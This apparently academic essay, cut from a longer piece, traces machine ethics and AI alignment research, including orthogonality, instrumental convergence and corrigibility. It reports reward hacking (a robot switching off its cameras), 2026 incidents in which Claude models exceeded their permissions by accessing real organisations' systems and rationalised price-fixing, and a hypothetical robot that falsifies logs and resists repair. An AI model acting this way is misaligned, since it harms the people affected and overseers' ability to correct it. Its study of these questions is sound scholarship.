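If programmers manage to give the AI rough copies of the first ten, it will sacrifice any amount of the other 235 for a small gain in those ten. For example, suppose people care about safety and liberty, and a future with ordinary freedoms scores 6 for safety and 8 for liberty. A future in which robots supervise everyone scores 10 for safety and −20 for liberty. The free future has the higher total, 14 against −10, but an AI that scores only safety compares 6 with 10 and chooses supervision. Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, which Yudkowsky cites, has roughly this plot. Yudkowsky conceded that human psychology doesn't use utility functions, but the argument requires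 only that people care about many things and that a list will miss some of them.

CEV still involves some moral philosophy. Christian Rovner, a contributor to the project's wiki, worried that a majority's extrapolated wishes might override an individual's rights, and Yudkowsky agreed that nothing in the scheme ruled this out. He replied that if he wrote in ten rights himself, he would get at least three of them wrong, and he would be imposing his own views on everyone else. But somebody still has to decide whose minds to extrapolate and how, and Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He proposed to begin with living human beings and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees.

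He did not think this was the hardest part of the problem. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and until somebody knew how to prevent that, its designer's moral views would make no difference to the outcome. He called arguing about what a Friendly AI should value "easy, fun, and distracting", though it was a large part of machine ethicists' work.

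Yudkowsky wrote that he had not seen any other proposal for AI morality that allowed for its authors being wrong. He did not name those authors or cite any work on machine ethics. His description fits Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics better than it fits "Prolegomena", which had already concluded that explicit principles would not work on their own.

### Bostrom and Chalmers bring the subject into universities

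Bostrom turned the mailing-list arguments into academic papers. He wrote in 1998 about how soon superintelligence might arrive and in 2002 about risks of human extinction, and he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" described a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Iva Smit, an editor of the volume it appeared in, wrote with Wallach and Allen soon afterwards, so the early machine ethics and alignment literatures shared at least one book. In 2012 Bostrom argued that a machine could combine high intelligence with almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and protect itself.

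David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness, took up Good's argument in a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He restated it as a series of premises. People will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI will lead to something more intelligent, and the process will continue, unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it. Philosophers could now say which premise they rejected. Chalmers also connected the subject to an old dispute in moral philosophy by asking whether very intelligent machines would become moral by reasoning, as a follower of Kant might expect, or whether, as Hume thought, reason leaves a being's ultimate goals open. If Hume was right, designers would have to get the goals right themselves. Like Good, Chalmers was writing about machines more intelligent than people, while machine ethics dealt with care robots and military robots.

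Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought most of this together. It called the task of keeping a superintelligence safe the control problem, and divided the possible solutions into limiting what the machine can do and shaping what it wants. In discussing how to shape what it wants, Bostrom considered explicit, top-down rules, but he illustrated them with Asimov's laws rather than anything machine ethicists had built. He preferred indirect methods, and his main example was CEV. The book gave little attention to SIAI's idea that a small team might itself build the first superintelligence.

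Brundage (2015) judged *Superintelligence* much clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier books on the subject. One of those was a 2012 collection that James Moor had co-edited, so at least one founder of machine ethics had taken an interest in the subject. *Superintelligence* also reached people who had never heard of the extropians. According to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), by November 2014 the book seemed to have heavily informed Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's often-repeated warnings. Scientists were debating it in public, though some had probably not yet had time to read it.

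### "Friendly AI" becomes "alignment"

The same autumn, MIRI stopped calling its subject Friendly AI. Drafts of its new research agenda still used the old name on 23 October 2014 but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a MIRI contributor to the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The contributor remembered that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had suggested "alignment" to MIRI earlier that year. Another contributor later asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name.

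The phrase was older than either of them remembered. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another discussion, points to a 2002 paper by Shapiro and Shachter on "value alignment", which had received only 18 citations. Russell switched to "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control", so nearly everyone who now says "AI alignment" got the term at least partly through MIRI.

MIRI dropped the word "value" because its researchers did not want people to think that learning human values was the whole problem. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), which MIRI released on 23 December, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make the agent cooperate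 when its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought most of the tractable research questions came from reliability.

Yudkowsky's order of priorities stayed the same after the change of name. Soares and Fallenstein drew on philosophers, but in the part on reliable agents they used theorists of rational choice such as David Lewis and Richard Jeffrey. Their example was an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it, although the copy is certain to do whatever the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that took that certainty into account. To illustrate another problem, they set philosophical difficulties aside and imagined an agent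 whose goal is to maximise the amount of diamond in the world. For the problem of learning what to value, they referred readers to Bostrom.

In 2015, Russell credited Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with showing how badly capable machines with the wrong values could behave, but he added a "much more immediate" reason to work on the problem: household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share many human values. He suggested that they could learn these values by observing people. This technique, called inverse reinforcement learning, was effectively bottom-up machine ethics under another name.

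*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) covered both machine ethics and the control of AI systems, but in separate parts. It listed machine ethics by name under law and ethics, with questions such as how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against the near certainty of costly damage to property. It put the control of AI systems under computer science.

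### Machine learning researchers join

In June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately. The paper was about accidents, which it defined as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer had some other objective in mind. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that talk of superintelligent agents with the wrong goals could become needlessly speculative, and that people could discuss accidents productively without it.

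They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, and it switches off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
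- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Several of these had come down from the AI risk community. Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking a generalisation of wireheading, and the vase raises the same difficulty as Yudkowsky's missing components, since a robot that is rewarded only for cleaning is indifferent to everything else. But they wanted a remedy that somebody could test. The simplest is to subtract a penalty for changing the world. If *R* is the reward for the task, *s₀* the state of the room at the start, *sₜ* its state now, *d* a measure of the difference between two states, and *λ* the weight of the penalty, the robot maximises

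$$R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot designed to minimize change in a room would try to stop everything else, including the people who work there, from changing it. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that only the robot's own effects count. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designers measure difference. A spinning fan, for example, constantly changes the room by one measure but not at all by another.

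The argument no longer involved an intelligence explosion or the question of what humanity would want on reflection. MIRI moved partly in the same direction. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems and noted that many of them already interested the wider machine learning community. The new subject matter also allowed more people to take part. A student with a computer could run an experiment on side effects without having any opinion about the singularity, just as machine ethicists had always been able to do their work without one.

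Amodei and colleagues expressed strong support in their introduction for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but did not mention machine ethics. Yet their discussion of side effects raised a moral question. They wanted to prevent side effects that harm others, because "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it". Ideally, they said, the robot should understand everyone its actions affect and avoid harming their interests. They didn't ask what it should do when those interests conflict, which was the question the Andersons had built their programs to answer.

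## What each community was afraid of

Machine ethicists mostly worried about harms, including deaths, that people could investigate afterwards and try to prevent from happening again. If a cleaning robot knocks over a vase, for example, somebody can buy a new one and reprogram the robot. The AI risk community worried about a mistake that would leave nobody able to investigate or correct it, such as building a superintelligence that turned the Earth into paperclips.

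### Machines in situations nobody foresaw

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, traced the danger to the way engineers build complicated systems. Hundreds of people in different companies may work on separate components of one machine, so perhaps nobody understands how the whole will respond to something new. Allen had run into a mild case of this. He drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, and when he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer treated the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. A human agent removed the flag when he phoned. The three asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused somebody they loved a life-saving operation.

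A machine can do harm without malfunctioning. Nobody would morally blame it, any more than they would blame a toaster that catches fire, but Allen and colleagues thought this did little to protect the people it might hurt. They therefore argued for building artificial moral agents.

The 2003 blackout, an example in Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, involved the further problem of speed, because the power plants' software acted too quickly for people to intervene. Danielson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought the example proved less than they wanted. A power grid is very different from a service robot, and many of the programs they discussed don't need to act so quickly. A company that uses software to collect personal data from the web, for example, has time to let a person check what the software is doing. It is also unclear what moral judgment would have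 added at the power plants, where better engineering might have been enough.

The case for machine ethics is stronger for a care robot. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* imagines people hiding in a cellar from soldiers who will kill them all if they find them. A robot nurse is looking after a baby, who starts to cry and won't be comforted. Wallach wrote that for simple applications, designers can anticipate every situation and program a response to each. But nobody who tested this robot in ordinary nurseries is likely to have thought of the cellar, so the robot would need a way to evaluate options itself. Wallach thought the scenario was unlikely but possible, since companies were already developing robots to care for elderly people and might eventually develop them for children.

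If nobody could build such judgment into machines, Wallach thought people would have to stop expanding the range of work they gave autonomous robots. Allen and colleagues similarly proposed returning more decisions to people. Both fallbacks assume that people will still be in charge when they discover the problem. Allen had little reason to question this because he doubted that a singularity was coming, and the 2006 article says flatly that advanced robots won't "enslave or exterminate us". Wallach did mention that future robots might want to override their restraints, and he concluded that designers should build moral propensities into the foundations of complex systems. But he expected near-term research to deal with existing or imminent technology.

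### One system beyond correction

The AI risk community started from the case where those fallbacks fail. After an intelligence explosion, by the time anyone noticed that a system's goals were wrong, that single system might be strong enough to stop people from changing them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) used "singleton" for an agent that has no serious rivals and can decide policy for the whole world.

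This can happen without anyone intending harm. Bostrom supported this claim with two theses, one about which goals an intelligent machine might have and the other about how it would pursue them.

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, whether it is stupid or brilliant. We therefore can't infer what a machine is trying to do from how intelligent it is. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a goal like that than one with human values.

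Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning, including at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Bostrom's view was therefore compatible with the existence of moral truths, since a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever makes a fully rational being respond to them.

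Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis. He excluded goals too complicated for a machine to use and goals about the machine's own intelligence, such as a wish to be less efficient. Anyone who denies this version, he argued, must accept the implausible claim that for some goal, a human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years could not build an efficient machine that pursued it. But Armstrong expected real designers to aim at a small range of goals, so he thought the thesis mattered to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

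The main objection is that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, pointed out that people who expect a superintelligence to escape our control mean general intelligence like that of humans, but more of it. People who say it could have any goal use the word for the ability to work out how to achieve a given goal. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them, so a machine that surpassed us in nearly everything should be able to do that too. A machine that can't might be unable to escape our control, like a program that plays Go better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board.

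In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that a machine needs a standard by which to judge its goals. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would still judge each goal by how many paperclips it leads to, so it would usually keep the goal it has. Häggström allowed for exceptions. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser adopted the new goal, and offered to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it agreed, the maximiser would switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

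This reply meets the objection unless three disputed claims are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Häggström conceded that he would be wrong if all three were true, but he doubted that they all were. Even if they were, people might not be safe, since the correct morality might favour replacing us with something happier.

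None of this shows that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have used the modest claim that a superintelligence could have terrible goals to support a much stronger claim about what its goals will probably be. Bostrom's thesis supports only the modest claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the separation between intelligence and values as unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection. He expected an intelligent alien to have recognisable motives, such as avoiding injury, because it too would have evolved, but he thought an AI could be less like us than the alien. An AI's goals therefore depend on how people build and train it, and can't be predicted from a thesis about all possible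 minds.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with pioneering work on the idea. A machine can't make paperclips after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he would then probably kill some.

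The argument about resources applies even to a machine with a small goal. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It might have miscounted, so it could use more equipment to check repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the machine can get more resources without giving anything up and has no better use for them, Bostrom saw no point at which it would stop.

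A simple calculation shows what it means to say that most goals favour staying switched on. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's goals by choosing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another. As an illustration, suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome and that an agent that stays on can bring about whichever it likes of *n* others. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so

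$$P(\text{staying on is better}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If a system can reach nine outcomes by staying on and only one by shutting down, staying on is the better choice for nine in ten randomly chosen goals. That proportion doesn't necessarily apply to the goals engineers give a system, because they don't choose them at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent need not pursue everything that would be useful to it. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments fall well short of this. He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals, as when an agent rewarded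 for having few dry tomatoes in view learned to put a bucket over its head. But he finds nothing in the known examples close to the degree of failure the argument requires, and many of them involve very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The refusal is weak evidence. Yampolskiy and Fox had already observed that a machine could predict people's answers to moral questions without any motivation to act on them. The AI company Anthropic mentions a supporting case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its model Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices in a test about running a business, although it had earlier called price-fixing unethical.

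Tarsney gives a more direct defence of the thesis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it often predicts little, because one can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. His defence doesn't answer Thorstad's point about agents that value other things as well, and he leaves open whether giving AI systems such values will be hard.

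Other philosophers disagree about the details. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to preserve those desires, as Bostrom thought, and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues instead that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the usefulness of self-preservation isn't enough to predict a disaster, since an agent would also have to be in a position where its resistance to shutdown could cause one.

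Bostrom himself had added a similar qualification, that an agent might not find it worth gathering more resources if it lacked easy ways to acquire and use them, or if it faced competitors as strong as itself. Instrumental convergence is therefore most alarming when the rest of the AI risk community's picture is true and one system is much stronger than everything around it. Machine ethicists did not expect such a system, so they could accept both theses without changing their plans.

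### What machine ethics could take for granted

In October 2009 Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, who came from the risk side, described the difference at a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo. Their paper, *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (2009), listed three typical assumptions of machine ethics: machines would have abilities between those of existing machines and those of humans, people would develop them in small steps, and a society of human agents would surround them. They thought these assumptions described the near future well and made the design problem much easier. But any of them could fail for machines at least as capable as people, and they thought the possible effects of such machines were large enough to make the problem worth studying in advance.

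The first assumption limits how much a machine's moral judgment has to cover. People can keep a machine of modest ability to a narrow job and check its decisions. A hospital robot's rules may have gaps, but the robot is unlikely to search for them, and a nurse may notice if it stumbles into one. Designers can't count on either safeguard when a machine is far more capable than its supervisors. Muehlhauser and Helm's imaginary Golem Genie, which would use unlimited power to enforce whatever moral principles people gave it, is an extreme case.

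Development in small steps lets people learn from mistakes. Suppose a robot that hands out medicine makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. That makes 100 harms, some of which may be serious, but nurses can report them and engineers can look for common causes. If half came from a single misread label, fixing that problem would halve the next year's total. By the standards of machine ethics, this robot could be a success, particularly if it made fewer mistakes than the people who did the job before it.

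Now suppose another system makes errors a hundred times less often, once in 10,000 decisions, but any error is irreversible and affects everybody. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 decisions is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

The second system does far better on average but is far more dangerous, because nobody could learn from its first error. Reducing the chance of disaster to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in a million. Engineers would have to reach that rate without ever having seen the failure they were trying to prevent, though they could study smaller, similar ones. This is why the AI risk community was interested in proofs and in machines that would not resist correction. By contrast, a machine ethicist could publish a program that usually gave the right answer and improve it later.

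The third assumption is that society constrains robots and the companies that make them. A company that sells a dangerous care robot faces lawsuits and angry customers, and a robot that depends on people for electricity and repairs can't ignore them for long. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yampolskiy and Fox quote, thought such constraints might keep working. If robots and people settled disputes by the same law and traded for what they wanted, people wouldn't need to care much what the robots' goals were. Even robots far more capable than us might respect our property if they used that law to keep the peace among themselves.

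Yampolskiy and Fox accepted this for machines of roughly human ability but rejected it for superintelligence. A machine much more powerful than humanity could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and people would have nothing to offer it in exchange for good behaviour. Yampolskiy and Fox also considered letting people inspect the machine's source code for signs that it was trustworthy, but that would work only while people were better at checking than the machine was at deceiving them.

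Hanson imagined many robots that would have reasons to uphold the law against one another. Yampolskiy and Fox's reply is strongest if a single machine is more powerful than the whole state. If they were right about that, a solution could not depend on incentives, and the machine would have to care about human welfare and keep caring about it as it improved itself.

### The agents of 2026

By 2026, AI agents were far more capable than the robots that machine ethicists had in mind, but people could still retrain them or switch them off. The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment show that such agents fit neither community's picture well. During cybersecurity tests, the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had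 left them connected to the real internet.

Part of this is familiar from machine ethics. The people who built and ran the tests had not foreseen the situation, and Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents, so Danielson's advice about fencing machines in would have helped. But some tests are not meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

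The models' behaviour was closer to what the AI risk community feared. Anthropic found recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. The models worked for between about 10 and 34 hours at a time, with no person directing each step. Still, in these four incidents Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide what had happened and no coordination between agents. One model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, although it went on attacking in most of Anthropic's later reruns. The incidents support the old worry about a machine that disregards whatever its task leaves out, but they aren't evidence that the models sought power for themselves or resisted shutdown.

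People were able to investigate and make changes, as machine ethicists had assumed, but it took time. Anthropic didn't find one January incident until August because its first search had missed the relevant records. In July the company had described the incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that it had relied too heavily on those statements. Anthropic was assessing its own products, which is a reason for caution about the reassuring findings. It has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

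Anthropic has since added tests and monitoring. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Developing machines in small steps is supposed to produce this kind of improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. Bostrom warned in 2012 that a machine might behave well only as long as its situation gave it reason to. Nothing in the incidents suggests that Claude was planning such a change in behaviour, but Anthropic's tests before release still failed to reveal how its models would behave on the real internet.

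## Artificial moral agents and utility maximizers: two descriptions of one machine

Machine ethicists described the machines they worried about as moral agents and asked how much ethics a machine could handle, while the AI risk community described them as optimizers and asked what a machine was maximizing. Both descriptions fit an ordinary care robot, but people using them would look for different faults.

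### Kinds of moral agent

James Moor distinguished four types of ethical agent. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose use has moral consequences, such as the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. An *implicit ethical agent*, such as an autopilot, has built-in safeguards but no ethical principles. An *explicit ethical agent* uses ethical principles to decide what to do. A *full ethical agent*, such as an ordinary adult, also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

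By these definitions, a pillbox with an alarm is an ethical-impact agent, and a dispenser that won't release a second dose too early is an implicit ethical agent. The Andersons' medicine-reminder robot, which used a principle to choose its actions, was an explicit ethical agent.

Wallach and Allen place machines on a scale of autonomy and moral sensitivity. Machines with little of either have *operational morality*, meaning that their designers and users have made the moral decisions in advance. Machines in the middle of the scale have *functional morality*. Vishwanath and Slavkovik point out that engineers can build these machines without first settling whether a machine can really be a moral agent.

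A machine's power matters little in either scheme. Moor's types depend on how ethics gets into a machine, so a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be an ethical-impact agent, in the same category as the robot jockey. Wallach and Allen's scale allows for such a machine, with extreme autonomy and almost no moral sensitivity, but their book was mostly about machines that people might build soon.

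Machine ethicists also asked how a machine would acquire its morals. Designers could program in moral principles from the top down, but they couldn't foresee every situation. If the machine instead learned its morals from the bottom up, they would have less control over what it learned. The philosopher Marcello Guarini took the bottom-up approach, training a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. The Andersons' programs combined the two, starting with a list of duties and learning from cases how to settle conflicts between them.

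### Objectives, proxies and correction

The alignment vocabulary comes largely from decision theory, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, as the robot did when it hurried down the hospital corridor with the medicine. Designers can rarely write down the utility function *U* they have in mind, so they give the machine a *proxy objective*, *Û*, that is easier to measure. A school that judges its teachers by test results is using a proxy for how much the children learn. *Misspecification* means that *Û* differs from *U* in a way that matters. The difference may do no harm for years, as long as the actions that score best on *Û* are also good. A more capable machine can consider more actions, so it is more likely to find one that scores well on *Û* and badly on *U*.

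A machine can also pursue the wrong objective even when its designers rewarded the right one. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Suppose every resident who took her medicine during training also put the cup on the table. The robot might learn to get cups onto tables, and nobody would notice until a resident put down a cup with the medicine still in it.

A *corrigible* machine lets people correct it, which means that it does not deceive or obstruct operators who want to retrain it or switch it off. Wiener warned about machines that people could no longer interfere with, and researchers who work on corrigibility try to make sure that people still can.

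None of these terms depends on a moral theory. They apply equally to a machine that counts grains of sand and to one that looks after patients. They have to be this general if a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal.

### The reminder robot as a moral agent

The Andersons' first ethical program was a utility maximizer. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, which applies Bentham's theory. For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from −2 to 2 and says how likely it is. JEREMY converts the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies it by the estimate, and adds up the results for everyone affected. This is an expected utility calculation with pleasure as the utility.

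They concluded that Bentham's theory was inadequate, because it could justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Machine ethicists therefore knew about utility maximization, but they treated it as one doubtful moral theory among several. The AI risk community used the same mathematics to predict what a machine would do, whether or not the action was right.

A later program, MedEthEx, advised doctors on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The user scored each option on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores ran from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

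One patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die without it. Trying again scores +2 for preventing harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his decision scores −2, −2 and +2. The program subtracts the scores for accepting from those for trying again, which gives +4, +4 and −3. It learned from this case and three others:

| Why the patient refuses | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Right answer |
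|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious beliefs rule out a life-saving antibiotic | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| False rumours about a drug that would only ease his symptoms | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| He wrongly believes he has no cancer, and chemotherapy would give him a few more months | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Depression, in the doctor's view, has resigned him to a facial growth that simple surgery could remove | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

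The right answers came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist. Anderson and colleagues said the ethicist's views reflected a general consensus.

MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples. The system starts with a rule so general that it endorses every answer, right or wrong. It then tightens the rule until it excludes all the wrong answers and keeps all the right ones. The result had four clauses. In this dilemma, the two clauses that recommend trying again amount to

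$$\Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -2 \quad\text{and}\quad (\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge 1 \;\text{ or }\; \Delta_{\text{good}} \ge 3)$$

where each *Δ* is the difference between the scores, as in the table. In words, the doctor should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a large benefit. The religious patient's autonomy difference is −3, so the doctor should accept his decision. The dilemma has only 18 possible combinations of scores, and the principle also gave the approved answer for the 14 that the program had not seen.

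Anderson and colleagues rejected the simpler method of giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results, because they thought it could not express how the duties are related. The four cases prove them right. Let the weights be *h* for preventing harm, *g* for doing good and *a* for autonomy, all positive. Accepting the religious refusal requires 4*h* + 4*g* < 3*a*, but trying again with the cancer patient requires 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*, so *h* + *g* would have to be both less than 0.75*a* and more than *a*. Ranking the duties in a strict order doesn't work either. If autonomy always comes first, the doctor gives up on the cancer patient, and if either of the other duties comes first, she overrides the religious patient's refusal.

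The Andersons then gave a similar principle to Nao, a humanoid robot that reminded patients to take their medicine. They treated telling a doctor about a refusal as equivalent to trying again. According to Anderson and Anderson, the doctor tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do, how much good taking it could do, and how long each effect would take. Just after a refusal, nothing has gone wrong yet. Notifying the doctor might then score 0, 0 and −2 relative to leaving the patient alone, so the robot does nothing. The difference for preventing harm rises as the hours pass, and once it reaches 1, the robot emails the doctor.

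But the 2010 version of the principle, for the robot, dropped the adviser's requirement that a refusal be less than fully autonomous before it is challenged. The robot was to challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or seriously neglect the patient's welfare. By that wording, it would report the religious patient whose decision MedEthEx accepted. The Andersons may only have simplified the principle for a popular magazine, but the doctor's instructions to the robot included nothing about the patient's reasons, and without that information it could not have applied the full version.

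In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) gave a later, more capable version of the robot seven duties and six possible actions: charge its battery, remind, engage with the patient, warn, notify and look for a task. When a reminder was due, reminding scored +1 for honouring commitments and every other action scored −1. For respecting autonomy, notifying the doctor scored −2 and warning scored −1. The robot's principle selected the reminder.

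### The same robot as a maximizer

The robot in this part is an imaginary one. Suppose a company trains a similar robot to maximize the number of doses that its log records as taken. The company chose this objective because the log is easy to count. If the robot reminds a resident honestly, she takes her medicine nine times in ten. If it writes "taken" in the log itself, the log records a dose every time:

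$$EU(\text{remind}) = 0.9 \qquad\qquad EU(\text{alter the log}) = 1.0$$

So the robot alters the log. The company wanted the resident to swallow the doses but used logged doses as the proxy, and the robot found an action that increases the number logged without increasing the number swallowed. It can do this without any ill will towards the resident or any idea of what a lie is.

The company might respond by auditing the log and subtracting a point for each false entry. If an audit catches a false entry with probability *p*, altering the log is worth 1 − *p*, so the robot becomes honest only if *p* is greater than 0.1. Checking one entry in twenty would not be enough. It would be enough if the fine were five points, because altering the log would then be worth only 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75. However, the larger fine would also give the robot a reason to find out which entries the auditors check.

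Suppose an engineer plans to repair the software so that the robot can no longer change the log. Over the following 30 days, the robot expects 30 logged doses without the repair and 27 with it. If it can foresee the repair and has some way to delay the engineer, the three extra logged doses give it a reason to do so. The robot is therefore not corrigible, even though nobody programmed it to resist.

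### What each description leaves out

The calculation with the log shows where the company's objective differs from its intentions, but not whether the resident should take the medicine. If the company could measure swallowed doses perfectly, the robot would have no reason to falsify anything, but it might well hide pills in her porridge. A refusal for religious reasons and a refusal based on a false rumour would both count simply as missed doses.

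A designer could add autonomy to the objective, but would then have to decide how much weight to give it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects that numerical rewards settle moral conflicts without anyone stating how. In her example, a delivery robot sees somebody drowning, but if it rushes across a narrow bridge to the rescue, it may push a person standing there into the river. Suppose, to add some numbers, that a rescue earns 10 points, pushing somebody in loses 10, and rushing carries a 30 per cent risk of doing so. Rushing then has an expected score of 7, so the robot goes. If pushing somebody in loses 40 points instead, the expected score is −2 and the robot waits. Whoever picks these numbers is answering a hard moral question, perhaps without noticing.

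Dargasz built a simulated robot that learns reasons instead, such as a rule that a person in the water creates a duty to attempt a rescue. A "moral judge" corrects the robot when it overlooks a reason or ranks two reasons wrongly. People can read and dispute the resulting rules more easily than a reward. The Andersons' programs had the same advantage, since a user could trace a decision to a clause and the clause to the cases behind it. But Dargasz's robot can use the same ranking of reasons in every context, and the MedEthEx cases show that such a ranking is sometimes too crude.

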